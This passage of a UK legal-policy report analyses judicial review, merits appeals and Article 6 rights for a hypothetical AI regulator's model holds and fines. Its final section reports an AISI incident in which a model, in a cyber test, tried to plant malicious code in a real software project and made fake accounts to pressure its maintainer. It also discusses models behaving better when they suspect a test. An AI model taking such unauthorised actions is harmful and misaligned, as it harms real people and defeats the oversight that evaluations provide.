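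*Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. Meta's lawyer, Monica Carss-Frisk, said companies like Meta could end up paying most of Ofcom's costs, even though the law covers many other services. Ofcom answered that the rules set only the maximum fine, not the amount a company would have to pay. It also relies on what it calls the plain reading of the Act, a strong point because Parliament did use the word "worldwide". Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer, thought Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain.

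Meta's claim was at least arguable. *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026), a High Court order of 22 May, records that Collins Rice gave permission on 6 March and that the court brought the hearing forward from November to 13 and 14 October. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Meta's UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted* that 5Rights intervened for Ofcom, while the games company Epic Games and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, backed Meta. The parties were still waiting for judgment in this case when the information notices ruling came out on 30 October, and no report of a judgment had appeared by early December.

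An AI statute could lead to the same dispute. Suppose the developer in the invented example earns £10 billion a year worldwide, including £500 million in the UK. A 10% cap would allow a fine of up to £1 billion if it applied to worldwide revenue, but only £50 million if it applied to UK revenue. The £200 million fine would be lawful under the first definition and four times the maximum under the second. If the statute left the definition to the regulator, a developer could challenge it long before facing a fine, as Meta has done. Parliament could avoid most of this uncertainty by defining revenue in the Act.

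### Unfair procedure and closed minds

A company normally has a right to know and answer the case against it before a public body makes a damaging decision. The closest precedent for a hold is probably a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. In 2009, the Treasury had ordered UK financial firms to stop dealing with the bank because of concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. The court set the order aside, partly because the Treasury had not warned the bank or heard from it first.

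The right to advance warning has exceptions, for instance where a warning would defeat the purpose of the order. This might well apply to open-weight models, because a developer warned of a planned hold could put the model online before the hold began, and no court could get it back. A regulator would find it harder to justify acting without notice against a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

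A decision is also unlawful if the public body had already made up its mind. This is called predetermination, and a challenger only has to show that a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of it. TikTok argued that Ofcom had wanted a database of information from the big platforms since at least late 2024, before it had considered the power it later used, and had then looked for a reason to justify the notices. According to the Administrative Court Blog, the judges accepted that Ofcom may well have thought such information desirable. But the law allows a public body to lean towards a decision, even strongly, if it is still willing to change its mind. Ofcom had consulted before it issued the notices, and the judges did not think its mind was closed.

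This standard allows a regulator to have strong views. The head of an AI regulator could say in January that she was very worried about a developer's next model and still lawfully impose a hold in February. But if she said the model would never launch in Britain whatever the tests showed, the developer would have a strong case.

### Failing to inquire, and irrationality

A public body must consider what its statute tells it to consider and take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. The second duty comes from a 1976 House of Lords case about schools in Tameside. That duty is fairly weak, because the public body decides how much to investigate and the court intervenes only if no reasonable body would have thought that was enough.

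Both duties came up when the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the rules for Category 1 in 2025. It sued the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology because ministers set the thresholds. A service falls into Category 1 if it has more than 34 million UK users and a "content recommender system", an algorithm that influences which content users see. The threshold drops to seven million if users can also forward or share content. Wikimedia feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that Wikimedia believed it would have to lose three quarters of its users, switch off important functions, or accept duties that did not fit the way Wikipedia works.

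Wikimedia and one of its users brought the claim on four grounds. Zar explains in *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's challenge to Online Safety Act thresholds* that the judge, Jeremy Johnson, gave permission on two of them (breach of a statutory duty and irrationality) and then dismissed both.

The statutory duty required the minister to consider how a service's size and functions affect how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Wikimedia argued that he should have separated a service's integral functions from its minor ones, because the minor ones were unlikely to make anything go viral. Johnson disagreed, and the law firm Wiggin quotes his finding that the duty was "pitched at an altogether higher level". The minister had received advice that a finer analysis would need further work from Ofcom, and it was unclear whether Ofcom had the power to do that work before the first regulations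 were in place.

The irrationality claim also failed. A claimant can argue that a decision is irrational because the result is unreasonable or because the reasoning has a serious gap. A threshold usually survives both arguments, even if it produces some odd results, because ministers are allowed to prefer a simple rule to an exact one. A developer would face the same difficulty in challenging a threshold based on computing power. The threshold would include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it would be easy to apply, and a court would probably accept that as a good enough reason for using it.

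Meta, TikTok and X also complained that Ofcom should have assessed the impact of its notices before sending them, under its general duty to do so for important proposals. *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the judges did not think individual notices reached the threshold for that duty. A hold would affect a company far more than a request for data, so Parliament would be wise to say whether the regulator must assess the impact on the developer and its customers before imposing one.

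Judges are especially cautious about calling a scientific judgement irrational. In a case about salmon fishing in the Severn estuary, the High Court found that the Environment Agency's strict catch limits had no rational scientific basis. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2016 and said that courts should allow an expert regulator a wide margin on technical questions. A developer that challenged a regulator's tests would therefore probably lose if the regulator had one competent expert who supported them, even if several other experts disagreed.

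A clear factual mistake is easier to challenge than a disputed judgement. Since 2004 the courts have been willing to set aside a decision based on a mistake about an established fact, if the mistake was material, caused unfairness and was not the challenger's fault. For example, if the regulator accidentally tested an old version of the model and the file names proved it, the developer could win without arguing about what the scores meant.

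### Convention rights and proportionality

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, public bodies must respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Companies have some of these rights, including freedom of expression under Article 10 and the protection of their property. A public body can restrict either, but only if the restriction is proportionate. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court set out in Bank Mellat, a court asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked without unacceptably weakening the aim, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the person affected.

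This takes the court closer to the merits than irrationality does. In 2011 the Court of Appeal heard a claim by Jon Gaunt, a radio presenter who had called a councillor a "Nazi" on air. Ofcom had found a breach of the broadcasting code, and Gaunt argued that the finding infringed his freedom of expression. The court agreed with Ofcom, but held that it had to decide for itself whether Ofcom had infringed his rights, while giving due weight to Ofcom's judgement as the specialist regulator.

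Wikimedia's Convention claims failed because neither Wikimedia nor its user could show that they were victims of a breach, as SCL's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim judicial review case* (2025) explains. Only a victim can rely on the Convention, and Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1.

Johnson stressed that the government's win was limited. Figueiredo (2025), in *Wikipedia loses UK Online Safety Act challenge; judge cautions against impact*, quotes his warning that the ruling was not "a green light" for Ofcom and the minister to run the regime in a way that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1, Wikimedia could bring a fresh challenge. If the Act's duties then made it impossible for Wikipedia to operate, the minister might have to consider changing the regulations or exempting some kinds of service.

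Ofcom published its first register in July 2026 and did not list Wikipedia in the top tier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Uber Eats, Airbnb face UK online safety duties, Wikipedia avoids top tier*). Wikimedia had lost its case but, at least for now, avoided the duties it went to court about. There is no evidence that the judge's warning influenced Ofcom, though the lawyers who worked on the register must have known about it.

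The court did rule on proportionality in the information notices case. X said its notice was the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and would cost millions of pounds to answer. The judges were not persuaded, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* adds that the companies had failed to show that the burden was disproportionate. A few million pounds is not much for companies of that size, and developers of frontier models would have the same difficulty if they objected to the cost of handing over test results.

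Property rights are a more promising argument for a developer. Nigel Mott, the fisherman in the salmon case, held a lease on a fishery that had caught about 600 salmon a year. The Environment Agency cut his limit to 30 and later to fewer than 25. He lost on irrationality but won on property rights, and in 2018 the Supreme Court agreed that it was disproportionate to take almost all the value of his lease without compensation. A developer would rely on this case if a regulator kept renewing a hold until the model was obsolete. It would be a weak argument against a single 90-day hold, because Mott permanently lost nearly all the value of his lease and courts do not normally treat a company's hoped-for profits as its property.

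Campaigners are in a worse position than developers here. A safety group that wanted the regulator to impose a hold might have enough interest to bring a claim of irrationality, but it could not use the Human Rights Act to argue that the model endangered other people's lives unless the group was itself a victim.

### What does a successful challenger get?

The court can quash a public body's decision and send it back, declare what the law is, forbid the body to act, or order it to do something the law requires. The court very rarely makes the decision itself.

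Since 2022 judges have also been able to suspend a quashing order. The decision then stays in force for a set time, on any conditions the court attaches, so that the public body can correct its mistake. The court can also limit a quashing order to the future, so that what the public body did before the ruling remains valid. Before making either kind of order, the judge must consider factors such as the interests of people who would benefit from an ordinary quashing order and of people who have relied on the decision.

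A suspended order would be very useful to an AI regulator. If a court found that the regulator had imposed a hold unfairly but feared the consequences of immediate release, it could keep the hold in place for 14 days while the regulator disclosed its evidence, heard the developer's reply and decided again. But the regulator might not be able to get such an order if Parliament copied section 168, which allows the Upper Tribunal only to dismiss an appeal or quash the decision. A developer could argue that this leaves no room for suspension, so an AI statute should settle the point expressly.

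A challenger can also prove that the regulator acted unlawfully and still get no remedy. The High Court must refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. If the regulator had misquoted one of 40 test results, it would argue that the other 39 justified the hold anyway. This argument is less persuasive when the regulator is accused of refusing to hear the developer at all, because nobody knows what the developer would have said. In a 1969 case, Mr Justice Megarry warned that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and judges have quoted this warning ever since.

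Damages are harder to get, because a public body does not owe them merely for acting unlawfully. The claimant has to show something more, such as a breach of its Convention rights or deliberate abuse of power. A claimant can much more easily recover money it has already paid. After the mobile companies won their case about spectrum fees, they sued to get the money back. Ofcom argued that it could lawfully have charged them the same amount if it had followed the right process, but the courts rejected that defence and the companies recovered more than £200 million. A developer that got its £200 million fine quashed could also expect its money back, at least until the regulator imposed a new fine, but a developer would probably get no compensation for three months of sales lost to an unlawful hold.

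### The invented hold in judicial review

Suppose the developer can challenge its 90-day hold only on judicial review grounds. It would probably raise most of the complaints below, though some are stronger than others.

| The developer's complaint | Ground | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is below the computing threshold in the Act | Acting outside the power | If the developer is right, the hold falls and the regulator cannot impose it again |
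| The regulator never disclosed its February test results | Unfair procedure | The developer probably wins, but the regulator can disclose them and decide again |
| The regulator tested the wrong version | Mistake of fact | The developer wins if nobody can dispute the mistake and it made a difference |
| The regulator never asked about the safeguards customers would get | Failure to inquire | Uncertain, and stronger if the developer had offered the information |
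| The tests were badly designed | Irrationality | The developer loses if competent experts disagree |
| 30 days would have been enough | Proportionality | The developer probably loses if the regulator can explain why it needed 90 |

The developer cares most about the complaints near the bottom of the table, because they concern whether the model is safe. It could win on those complaints in a merits appeal, but in judicial review its lawyers would spend most of their time on whether the regulator disclosed the right documents and asked the right questions.

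Judicial review can still help the developer. If the regulator has to disclose its test results, the developer may have a good answer to them. For example, if the February tests were run without a safeguard that every customer would get, the developer could point this out, and an honest regulator might shorten the hold or drop it. The court would not need to understand the tests to improve the decision in this way.

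The time limits are also a problem. If the regulator notified the developer of the hold on 20 February, a one-month limit would expire on 20 March and the outer limit for judicial review on 20 May, nine days before the hold ended. The developer would be unlikely to wait that long, and a judge could refuse permission if it did, because claimants must also act promptly. A safety group that thought the 90-day hold was too short would have more difficulty. If it had three months to seek permission, as outsiders will under the new rule for Online Safety Act appeals, it could apply in time and still have almost no chance of a ruling before the developer released the model.

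For the £200 million fine, the Upper Tribunal would likewise review whether the regulator had a rational basis for thinking the developer had deliberately withheld its test data, had put the allegation to the developer fairly and had followed its own penalty policy. It would not decide for itself whether the developer had deliberately withheld the data. If the regulator had ignored an engineer's statement that the data was lost in a server failure, the tribunal could quash the fine and direct the regulator to consider the statement. The regulator might then disbelieve the engineer and impose the same fine again.

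## Why do UK statutes set different standards for different decisions?

When a bank challenges a fine from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Upper Tribunal hears the evidence afresh and sets the fine itself. It cannot do this with an Ofcom fine under the Online Safety Act. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) also applies different standards, even within the Competition Act. It decides most appeals under that Act on the merits, but according to its website, it applies judicial review principles to disputes about commitments, which are promises a company makes so that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) will close a case.

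Parliament can therefore choose the tribunal and the standard separately, and UK law already combines them in many ways.

| Decision | Where the company goes | Standard | If the company wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The CMA blocks a merger | CAT | Judicial review principles | The CMA usually decides again |
| Ofcom makes a telecoms decision | CAT | Judicial review principles since 2017 | Ofcom usually decides again |
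| The CMA designates a large technology company or sets rules for it | CAT | Judicial review principles | The CMA usually decides again |
| The CMA fines that company for breaking the rules | CAT | Merits | The CAT cancels or lowers the fine |
| Ministers block a takeover on security grounds | High Court | Judicial review | Ministers usually decide again |
| Ministers fine the buyer for disobeying | High Court | Appeal | The court cancels or lowers the fine |
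| A cyber security regulator issues an enforcement notice or a fine | First-tier Tribunal | Four listed grounds, applied on judicial review principles | The regulator decides again |

Under most of these laws, a company can have a fine examined more closely than an order, even if the order costs it far more. The cyber security rules and the Online Safety Act are exceptions.

### Mergers, telecoms and national security

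When the CMA blocks a merger, it predicts what would happen to prices and choice if the companies combined. Section 120 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lets anyone aggrieved by the decision apply to the CAT, which can quash all or part of it and send it back to the CMA. Meta applied after the CMA told it to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. In 2022 the CAT rejected most of Meta's case but found that the CMA had kept relevant information from the company. The CMA reconsidered the merger and reached the same conclusion, and Meta sold Giphy in 2023.

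Section 120 does not cover fines. If the CMA fines a company for withholding documents during a merger inquiry, the company has 28 days to appeal under section 114 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*. The CAT can cancel or lower the fine, but cannot raise it. The £200 million fine for withholding test data in the invented example is much the same kind of penalty.

Telecoms appeals were decided on the merits until section 87 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* inserted section 194A into the *Communications Act 2003*, which applied judicial review principles instead. In a January 2024 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2024), Lord Vaizey, who had dealt with the issue as a minister, said a merits appeal meant having the whole trial again. But he thought the phone companies had had a point, because redoing Ofcom's calculations could be worth £50 million, £100 million or even £200 million.

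The 2017 change had less effect than it first seemed to, because the UK kept the European rule that telecoms appeals must take the merits duly into account, and the CAT held that the rule still bound it after Brexit. A minister told peers that people often call the resulting standard "judicial review-plus" (*Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2024).

Parliament has since removed this extra attention to the merits for network security. Section 194A now requires the CAT to review Ofcom's main telecoms security decisions "without taking any special account of the merits". Ministers who wanted an AI regulator's holds to survive legal challenge might well use the same wording.

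The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* treats orders and fines differently. Ministers can block an acquisition or order the buyer to undo it. The buyer can seek judicial review of the order, but under section 49 it must file its claim within 28 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. If ministers fine the buyer for disobeying the order, section 50 allows it 28 days to appeal to the High Court, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

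L1T FM, an investment company, brought the first judicial review of an order under the Act after ministers told it to sell a broadband business. Greenwoods' *What happened in the first judicial review of the NSI Act?* reports that in late 2024 the High Court found the government's approach fair and proportionate and confirmed that ministers have broad discretion over national security. A hold based on security risks would closely resemble that order, so the courts would probably treat a developer's challenge to it similarly.

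### The cyber security rules

The cyber security rules treat orders and fines alike. An energy company, for example, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal if its regulator designates it as an operator of an essential service, serves an enforcement notice on it or fines it. Part 5 of the rules, *Enforcement and penalties*, gives four grounds of appeal:

- The regulator made a material error about the facts.
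- It broke the procedural requirements in the rules, and this substantially prejudiced the company.
- It got the law wrong.
- Its decision was irrational in some other material way, which includes being unreasonable or disproportionate, and this substantially prejudiced the company.

The first ground seems broader than judicial review, which normally corrects a factual mistake only if nobody can seriously dispute that it was a mistake. But regulation 19B of *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* also requires the tribunal to apply judicial review principles, which may narrow the ground. Suppose a regulator fined a company for leaving a known flaw unrepaired for six months, and the company said it had repaired the flaw after six weeks. The first ground seems to let the tribunal decide which was true. On a strict reading of regulation 19B, the tribunal would ask only whether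 the regulator had a rational basis for believing six months.

A company that wins its appeal gets a new decision from the same regulator. Under regulation 19B that decision is final, so the company apparently cannot appeal again, though it might still seek judicial review.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend these rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the version introduced in November 2025, in which clause 22 and Schedule 1 cover enforcement and appeals. Clause 31 may matter more to developers because it deals with appeals under future regulations. Ministers might therefore be able to choose the standard for new duties without another Act, perhaps including for the AI duties they proposed in October. Part 4 of that version would also let ministers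 give companies directions for national security purposes. None of its clauses has a heading about appeals, so a company that wanted to challenge a direction would probably need judicial review.

Other recent statutes also tend to use judicial review. *Challenging regulatory decisions* (2025), an overview by the law firm Milbank, finds it in the laws on subsidies, takeovers and digital markets, with some exceptions. Parliament took about a year to settle the exception for digital markets fines.

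### The argument over digital markets

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, the CMA could designate the largest technology companies as having "strategic market status", then set conduct requirements for them and fine them up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking those requirements. When ministers introduced the Bill in April 2023, judicial review principles applied to challenges to all of these decisions, including the fines.

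The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Digital Markets, Consumer and Competition Bill* (2023) records that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all asked for merits appeals when they gave evidence to peers that June. Kyle Andeer of Apple objected that the CMA would decide who was covered, write the rules and enforce them, and thought a tribunal should check its evidence as well as its procedure. Monica Ariño of Amazon said the CMA was bound to make mistakes in such a new regime. Ariño, who had worked at Ofcom, pointed out that Ofcom had built its expertise while companies could still appeal on the merits.

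Microsoft's Chloe MacEwen suggested merits appeals for the first ten years, followed by a review. She also had to explain why Microsoft had earlier told the CMA that it supported "independent judicial review". She said that in American English the phrase meant scrutiny by a judge.

The companies had a reasonable point about discretion. In *Appeals of Digital Markets Unit decisions*, a guest post for the trade body techUK, the Linklaters lawyer Egerton-Doyle (2023) noted that the Bill itself placed no obligations on the technology companies, so their obligations would depend entirely on what the CMA decided to require. An AI statute that let a regulator hold any model it thought dangerous would leave just as much to the regulator's discretion.

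Smaller rivals, publishers and consumer groups wanted to keep judicial review. Stowell (2023), a letter from the chair of the Lords committee to the business secretary, set out their evidence. Richard Stables, who runs the price comparison site Kelkoo, said a merits appeal would mean arguing every contested issue again. Damien Geradin, a competition law professor, said legal challenges typically took five years or more, by which time the complainant was bankrupt or the market had changed.

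Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told the committee that companies in Competition Act cases contested every step, and that judicial review would encourage them to cooperate. She also denied that judicial review was superficial. The Giphy judgment was more than 100 pages long, and over 50 of them dealt with the CMA's analysis.

Stowell's committee agreed with the challengers. It also rejected two compromises, judicial review-plus and merits appeals with a time limit, because a deadline would give the regulator less time to do the same work. Ministers didn't want the hybrid either. Paul Scully, then technology minister, thought it would leave companies unsure how appeals would work, according to Tech Monitor.

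The lobbying continued into the autumn. Press Gazette reported that a group including news publishers, DuckDuckGo and Skyscanner had written to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, because they feared that companies with "unlimited legal budgets" would exploit a wider appeal. Holyrood reported in October that Stowell had written to him too. The government still amended the Bill in November, keeping judicial review for most decisions but giving companies a merits appeal against penalties.

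Many peers disliked the idea of full appeals against fines when they debated it in January 2024. Baroness Stowell did not see how a tribunal could reconsider a fine without reopening the finding that the company had broken the rules. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the CMA, called this "review drift". He added that UK fines were already too low to deter large companies, and that the CAT's record suggested full appeals would reduce them further. Baroness Harding, who had run a telecoms company, asked why technology giants needed more protection from fines than small phone companies did.

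Peers had not always supported judicial review so strongly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, opposed the telecoms change in 2017, remarking on how many decisions had proved to be clearly wrong on a merits appeal. He was now defending judicial review, and when Tyrie quoted the remark back to him, he replied that "that was then and this is now".

Viscount Camrose, the minister in charge, gave several reasons for treating fines differently. A fine comes at the end of the process, when the CMA's rules are already in place, so it affects other businesses less. It depends mainly on what the company has done, whereas designation and conduct requirements depend on expert judgements about the future. He also thought that the CAT should be able to change fines because they could reach 10% of global turnover, and it already had that power under the Enterprise Act.

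Baroness Jones, who led for Labour, tried again in March to restore judicial review for fines, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets* (2024). The Commons and Lords exchanged amendments until late May, but fines and most other decisions kept different standards. Section 103 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies judicial review principles to most of the CMA's digital markets decisions but excludes any decision "about the imposition of a penalty". Section 89 of the same Act sends penalties to the CAT under section 114, the same route as merger fines.

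Camrose's distinction between past facts and future judgements is the best reason for the split, and it suits AI well. His point about consistency with the Enterprise Act is weaker, because Parliament had just chosen judicial review for Ofcom's online safety fines. Some peers suspected that the companies' lobbying was the real reason. The companies had lobbied for merits appeals against every decision, but got them only for fines.

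Stowell's worry is harder to dismiss. Camrose assured peers that a company could not use a penalty appeal to dispute the breach itself, but section 114 lets it object to the "imposition" of a fine as well as the amount. A developer fined £200 million for withholding data would naturally argue that it should pay nothing because it had not withheld any. Even if the CAT refused to hear that argument, it would have to assess how serious the breach was, and would hear the same evidence from the same engineers about the missing data. An AI statute should state clearly whether the tribunal can decide that no breach happened.

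### Do these arguments work for AI?

Merits appeals catch errors. The remark that Tyrie quoted was about telecoms, where many disputes were over costs and prices and a tribunal could redo the calculation. A tribunal could correct some mistakes about an AI model in the same way, such as counting a failed test as a pass. But it has no calculation to redo when the regulator forecasts that a model would help criminals. It could replace the regulator's estimate with its own and still be wrong, and the phenytoin case showed that the CAT can add errors of its own.

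Severity does not explain the current law very well. L1T FM had to sell a business and could get only judicial review, while a company given a small fine for disobeying the same kind of order could have asked the High Court to reduce the fine. If severity decided the standard, 90-day holds would also need the fuller appeal, since one could easily cost a developer more than £200 million. Fines differ from forced sales and holds because they punish wrongdoing, and because the public is usually in no danger while a tribunal checks whether the company deserved the punishment.

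Ariño's argument about new regimes is stronger for AI than it was for digital markets. The CMA had studied those markets for years before it got its powers, whereas a frontier AI regulator might have to judge a model unlike any it had tested. But the tribunal would be new to the subject too. Matt Foster of Meta admitted to the Lords committee that a court would probably not know better than an expert regulator. He wanted merits appeals because they allow expert witnesses. These witnesses would help if the regulator had overlooked a flaw in its tests, but much less if good scientists disagreed about the results.

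A second opinion inside the regulator might deal with some of these errors sooner. Jason Furman, the economist whose 2019 review shaped the digital markets regime, thought that if companies lost the right to appeal on the merits, the CMA's decision-making should become more independent. Tyrie gave the FCA as an example, because a separate committee there takes many enforcement decisions. Before imposing a hold, an AI regulator could have a similar committee question the testers, so a developer could benefit without going to court.

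The case for judicial review depends heavily on the claim that it is faster than a merits appeal, and the evidence for this is mixed. Foster cited research by Linklaters which found that judicial review was no quicker. MacEwen argued that it could be slower, because a court that finds an error has to send the decision back instead of ending the dispute. Neither was a neutral witness, and the two routes are hard to compare fairly because they handle such different cases. Judicial review hearings are usually shorter because they rarely involve witnesses, but the hearing accounts for only part of the delay.

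In 2023, Apple stopped a Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming with a narrow legal challenge. The challenge concerned the CMA's statutory deadlines, not whether Apple had done anything wrong. Apple applied to the Competition Appeal Tribunal for a review under section 179 of the Enterprise Act, where judicial review principles apply. The tribunal ruled for Apple on 31 March (*Apple Inc and Others v Competition and Markets Authority*, 2023), and the investigation stopped. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling that November, but the CMA said the investigation would stay on hold until it was clear whether the case would go to the Supreme Court.

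Corie Wright of Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, argued that the regulator would understand complex digital systems better than a court. This should be true of a well-staffed AI regulator, but judges defer to regulators because they assume regulators have that expertise. Cardell expected an "uphill battle" to keep hiring technical specialists for the CMA, and an AI regulator would have to compete for staff with the developers it supervised. If it had only a handful of people who could design a dangerous-capability test, a court would have less reason to trust its judgement.

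Opponents of merits appeals also feared that rich companies would litigate for tactical reasons. Harding had found a claim by Apple's former general counsel that the company had a legal budget of $1 billion a year. Narrowing the grounds limits what such companies can argue, and therefore reduces the staff and money the regulator needs to defend itself. It does not stop them from suing, as Meta, TikTok and X have shown with their claims against Ofcom.

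Baroness Jones thought companies would drag out penalty appeals because they do not have to pay until the case ends. Camrose replied that this would also have been true under judicial review. Section 114 lets the CAT charge interest on a fine it has reduced, so delay may still cost companies money. If a hold stayed in force during a challenge, developers would have less reason to drag out the case because they would want the hold lifted as soon as possible.

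### Does a large fine require a full appeal?

Foster also told the Lords committee that severe competition penalties are quasi-criminal and that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights therefore requires a court with "full jurisdiction". Parliament could not answer that argument simply by preferring a faster system. He exaggerated when he said that the digital markets regime would be the first to combine severe penalties with no merits appeal, since the cyber security rules already applied judicial review principles to fines. A few months later, the Online Safety Act applied those principles to much larger fines.

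Article 6 entitles people and companies to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when a decision determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. The European Court of Human Rights lets a regulator such as the CMA impose fines itself if the company can then go to a court with full jurisdiction. What full jurisdiction requires depends on the kind of case, and it is not always a complete rehearing.

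In Bryan v United Kingdom (1995), a farmer had put up two brick buildings without planning permission. He said they were barns, but the council thought they looked like houses and ordered him to demolish them. A planning inspector held an inquiry and largely upheld the order. The inspector was not independent, because the government could remove him from the case at any time, and the High Court could hear an appeal only on points of law. The European Court still found no breach of Article 6. It considered the subject of the decision, how the inspector had reached it and what the farmer wanted to dispute. Planning decisions involve a lot of policy, the inquiry had been fair, and the farmer was no longer contesting the main facts by the time he reached the High Court.

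The result was different in Tsfayo v United Kingdom in 2006. A woman had applied late for housing benefit and said she had a good reason. The board that disbelieved her included councillors from the council that would have to pay. The High Court could not hear her evidence and decide whether she was telling the truth, and the European Court held that this breached Article 6. The board was deciding a simple question of fact, without using special expertise or making policy, and she never got an independent decision on that question.

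A hold would be much closer to Bryan, because it would prevent harm rather than punish and would rest on a specialist judgement about risk. Judicial review would probably satisfy Article 6 if the regulator had shown the developer its evidence and listened to the reply. The developer would have a better argument that judicial review was not enough if the dispute was about a plain fact, such as whether one of its employees had told the regulator about a dangerous flaw.

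A stricter test applies to fines. The European Court decides for itself whether a penalty is criminal by looking at how national law classifies it, the nature of the offence and how severe the punishment could be. A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, meant to punish and deter, would very probably count as criminal under Article 6.

The leading case on such fines is Menarini v Italy, from 2011. Italy's competition authority had fined a company €6 million for fixing prices and sharing the market for diabetes tests. The European Court treated the fine as criminal but allowed the authority to impose it, because the Italian courts had full jurisdiction. Full jurisdiction here meant the power to quash the decision in every respect, on questions of fact as well as law. The Italian courts described their role as checking legality, but the European Court found that they had examined the authority's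 evidence and reasoning, and could check whether the fine was proportionate and change it. One of the seven judges dissented because he thought the Italian courts had deferred too much to the authority.

The narrow review of fines under section 168 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* may be open to challenge on this point, but the Upper Tribunal could still meet much of the Menarini test. Under the Human Rights Act, courts and tribunals must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible, and in judicial review they can examine a decision more closely when Convention rights are at stake. In a 2001 case about forced medical treatment, the Court of Appeal held that a patient could have the doctors cross-examined so that the judge could decide whether the treatment was justified. The Upper Tribunal could likewise hear witnesses, decide a disputed fact and quash a disproportionate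 fine.

The tribunal's inability to set a new amount is harder to resolve through interpretation. English versions of the full-jurisdiction test usually refer to a power to "quash" the decision, which the Upper Tribunal has. The Menarini judgment is in French and uses "réformer", which is closer to "revise" or "alter". Ofcom could respond by citing Sigma Radio Television v Cyprus, a 2011 case about fines on a broadcaster, in which the European Court accepted a review that could only annul the regulator's decisions. But the Court considered that case under the civil part of Article 6, and the fines were far smaller than those Ofcom can impose.

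The Act is therefore probably compatible with Article 6 if the Upper Tribunal is willing to examine the facts closely. The engineer's account of the server failure would test this in the hypothetical appeal over the £200 million fine. If the tribunal asked only whether the regulator had a rational basis for disbelieving him, it would repeat the mistake in Tsfayo, this time with a penalty that is criminal in nature. If it heard the engineer and decided whether to believe him, Article 6 would be much less of a problem, but the appeal would closely resemble the merits appeal that Parliament chose not to provide.

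The Upper Tribunal cannot declare an Act incompatible with the Convention, so a developer that lost this argument there would have to take it to a higher court. The Court of Appeal can make that declaration, but the Act would remain in force and the fine would still stand. Parliament could avoid most of this litigation by copying section 50 of the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the court cancel or reduce a fine, and by stating that the court can decide disputed facts for itself.

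## How would disputed or secret test results be examined?

Both sides in a dispute about a hold could accept every figure in the regulator's test report and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. AISI faced this problem in 2026, after one of its own tests went wrong. In July it set a cyber security challenge for Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the US developer Anthropic, and left it connected to the internet. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

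AISI published its explanation on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). For the technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 100 simulated cyber security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the models' stated reasons for not doing so.

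| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
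| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. One explanation is better training, which Anthropic had suggested in September when writing about separate incidents. AISI is less sure, because the newer models more often said that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 said this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse with customers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents these views as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic.

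The two zero scores are also hard to compare. GPT-5.5 did not attack mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack if the task were easier.

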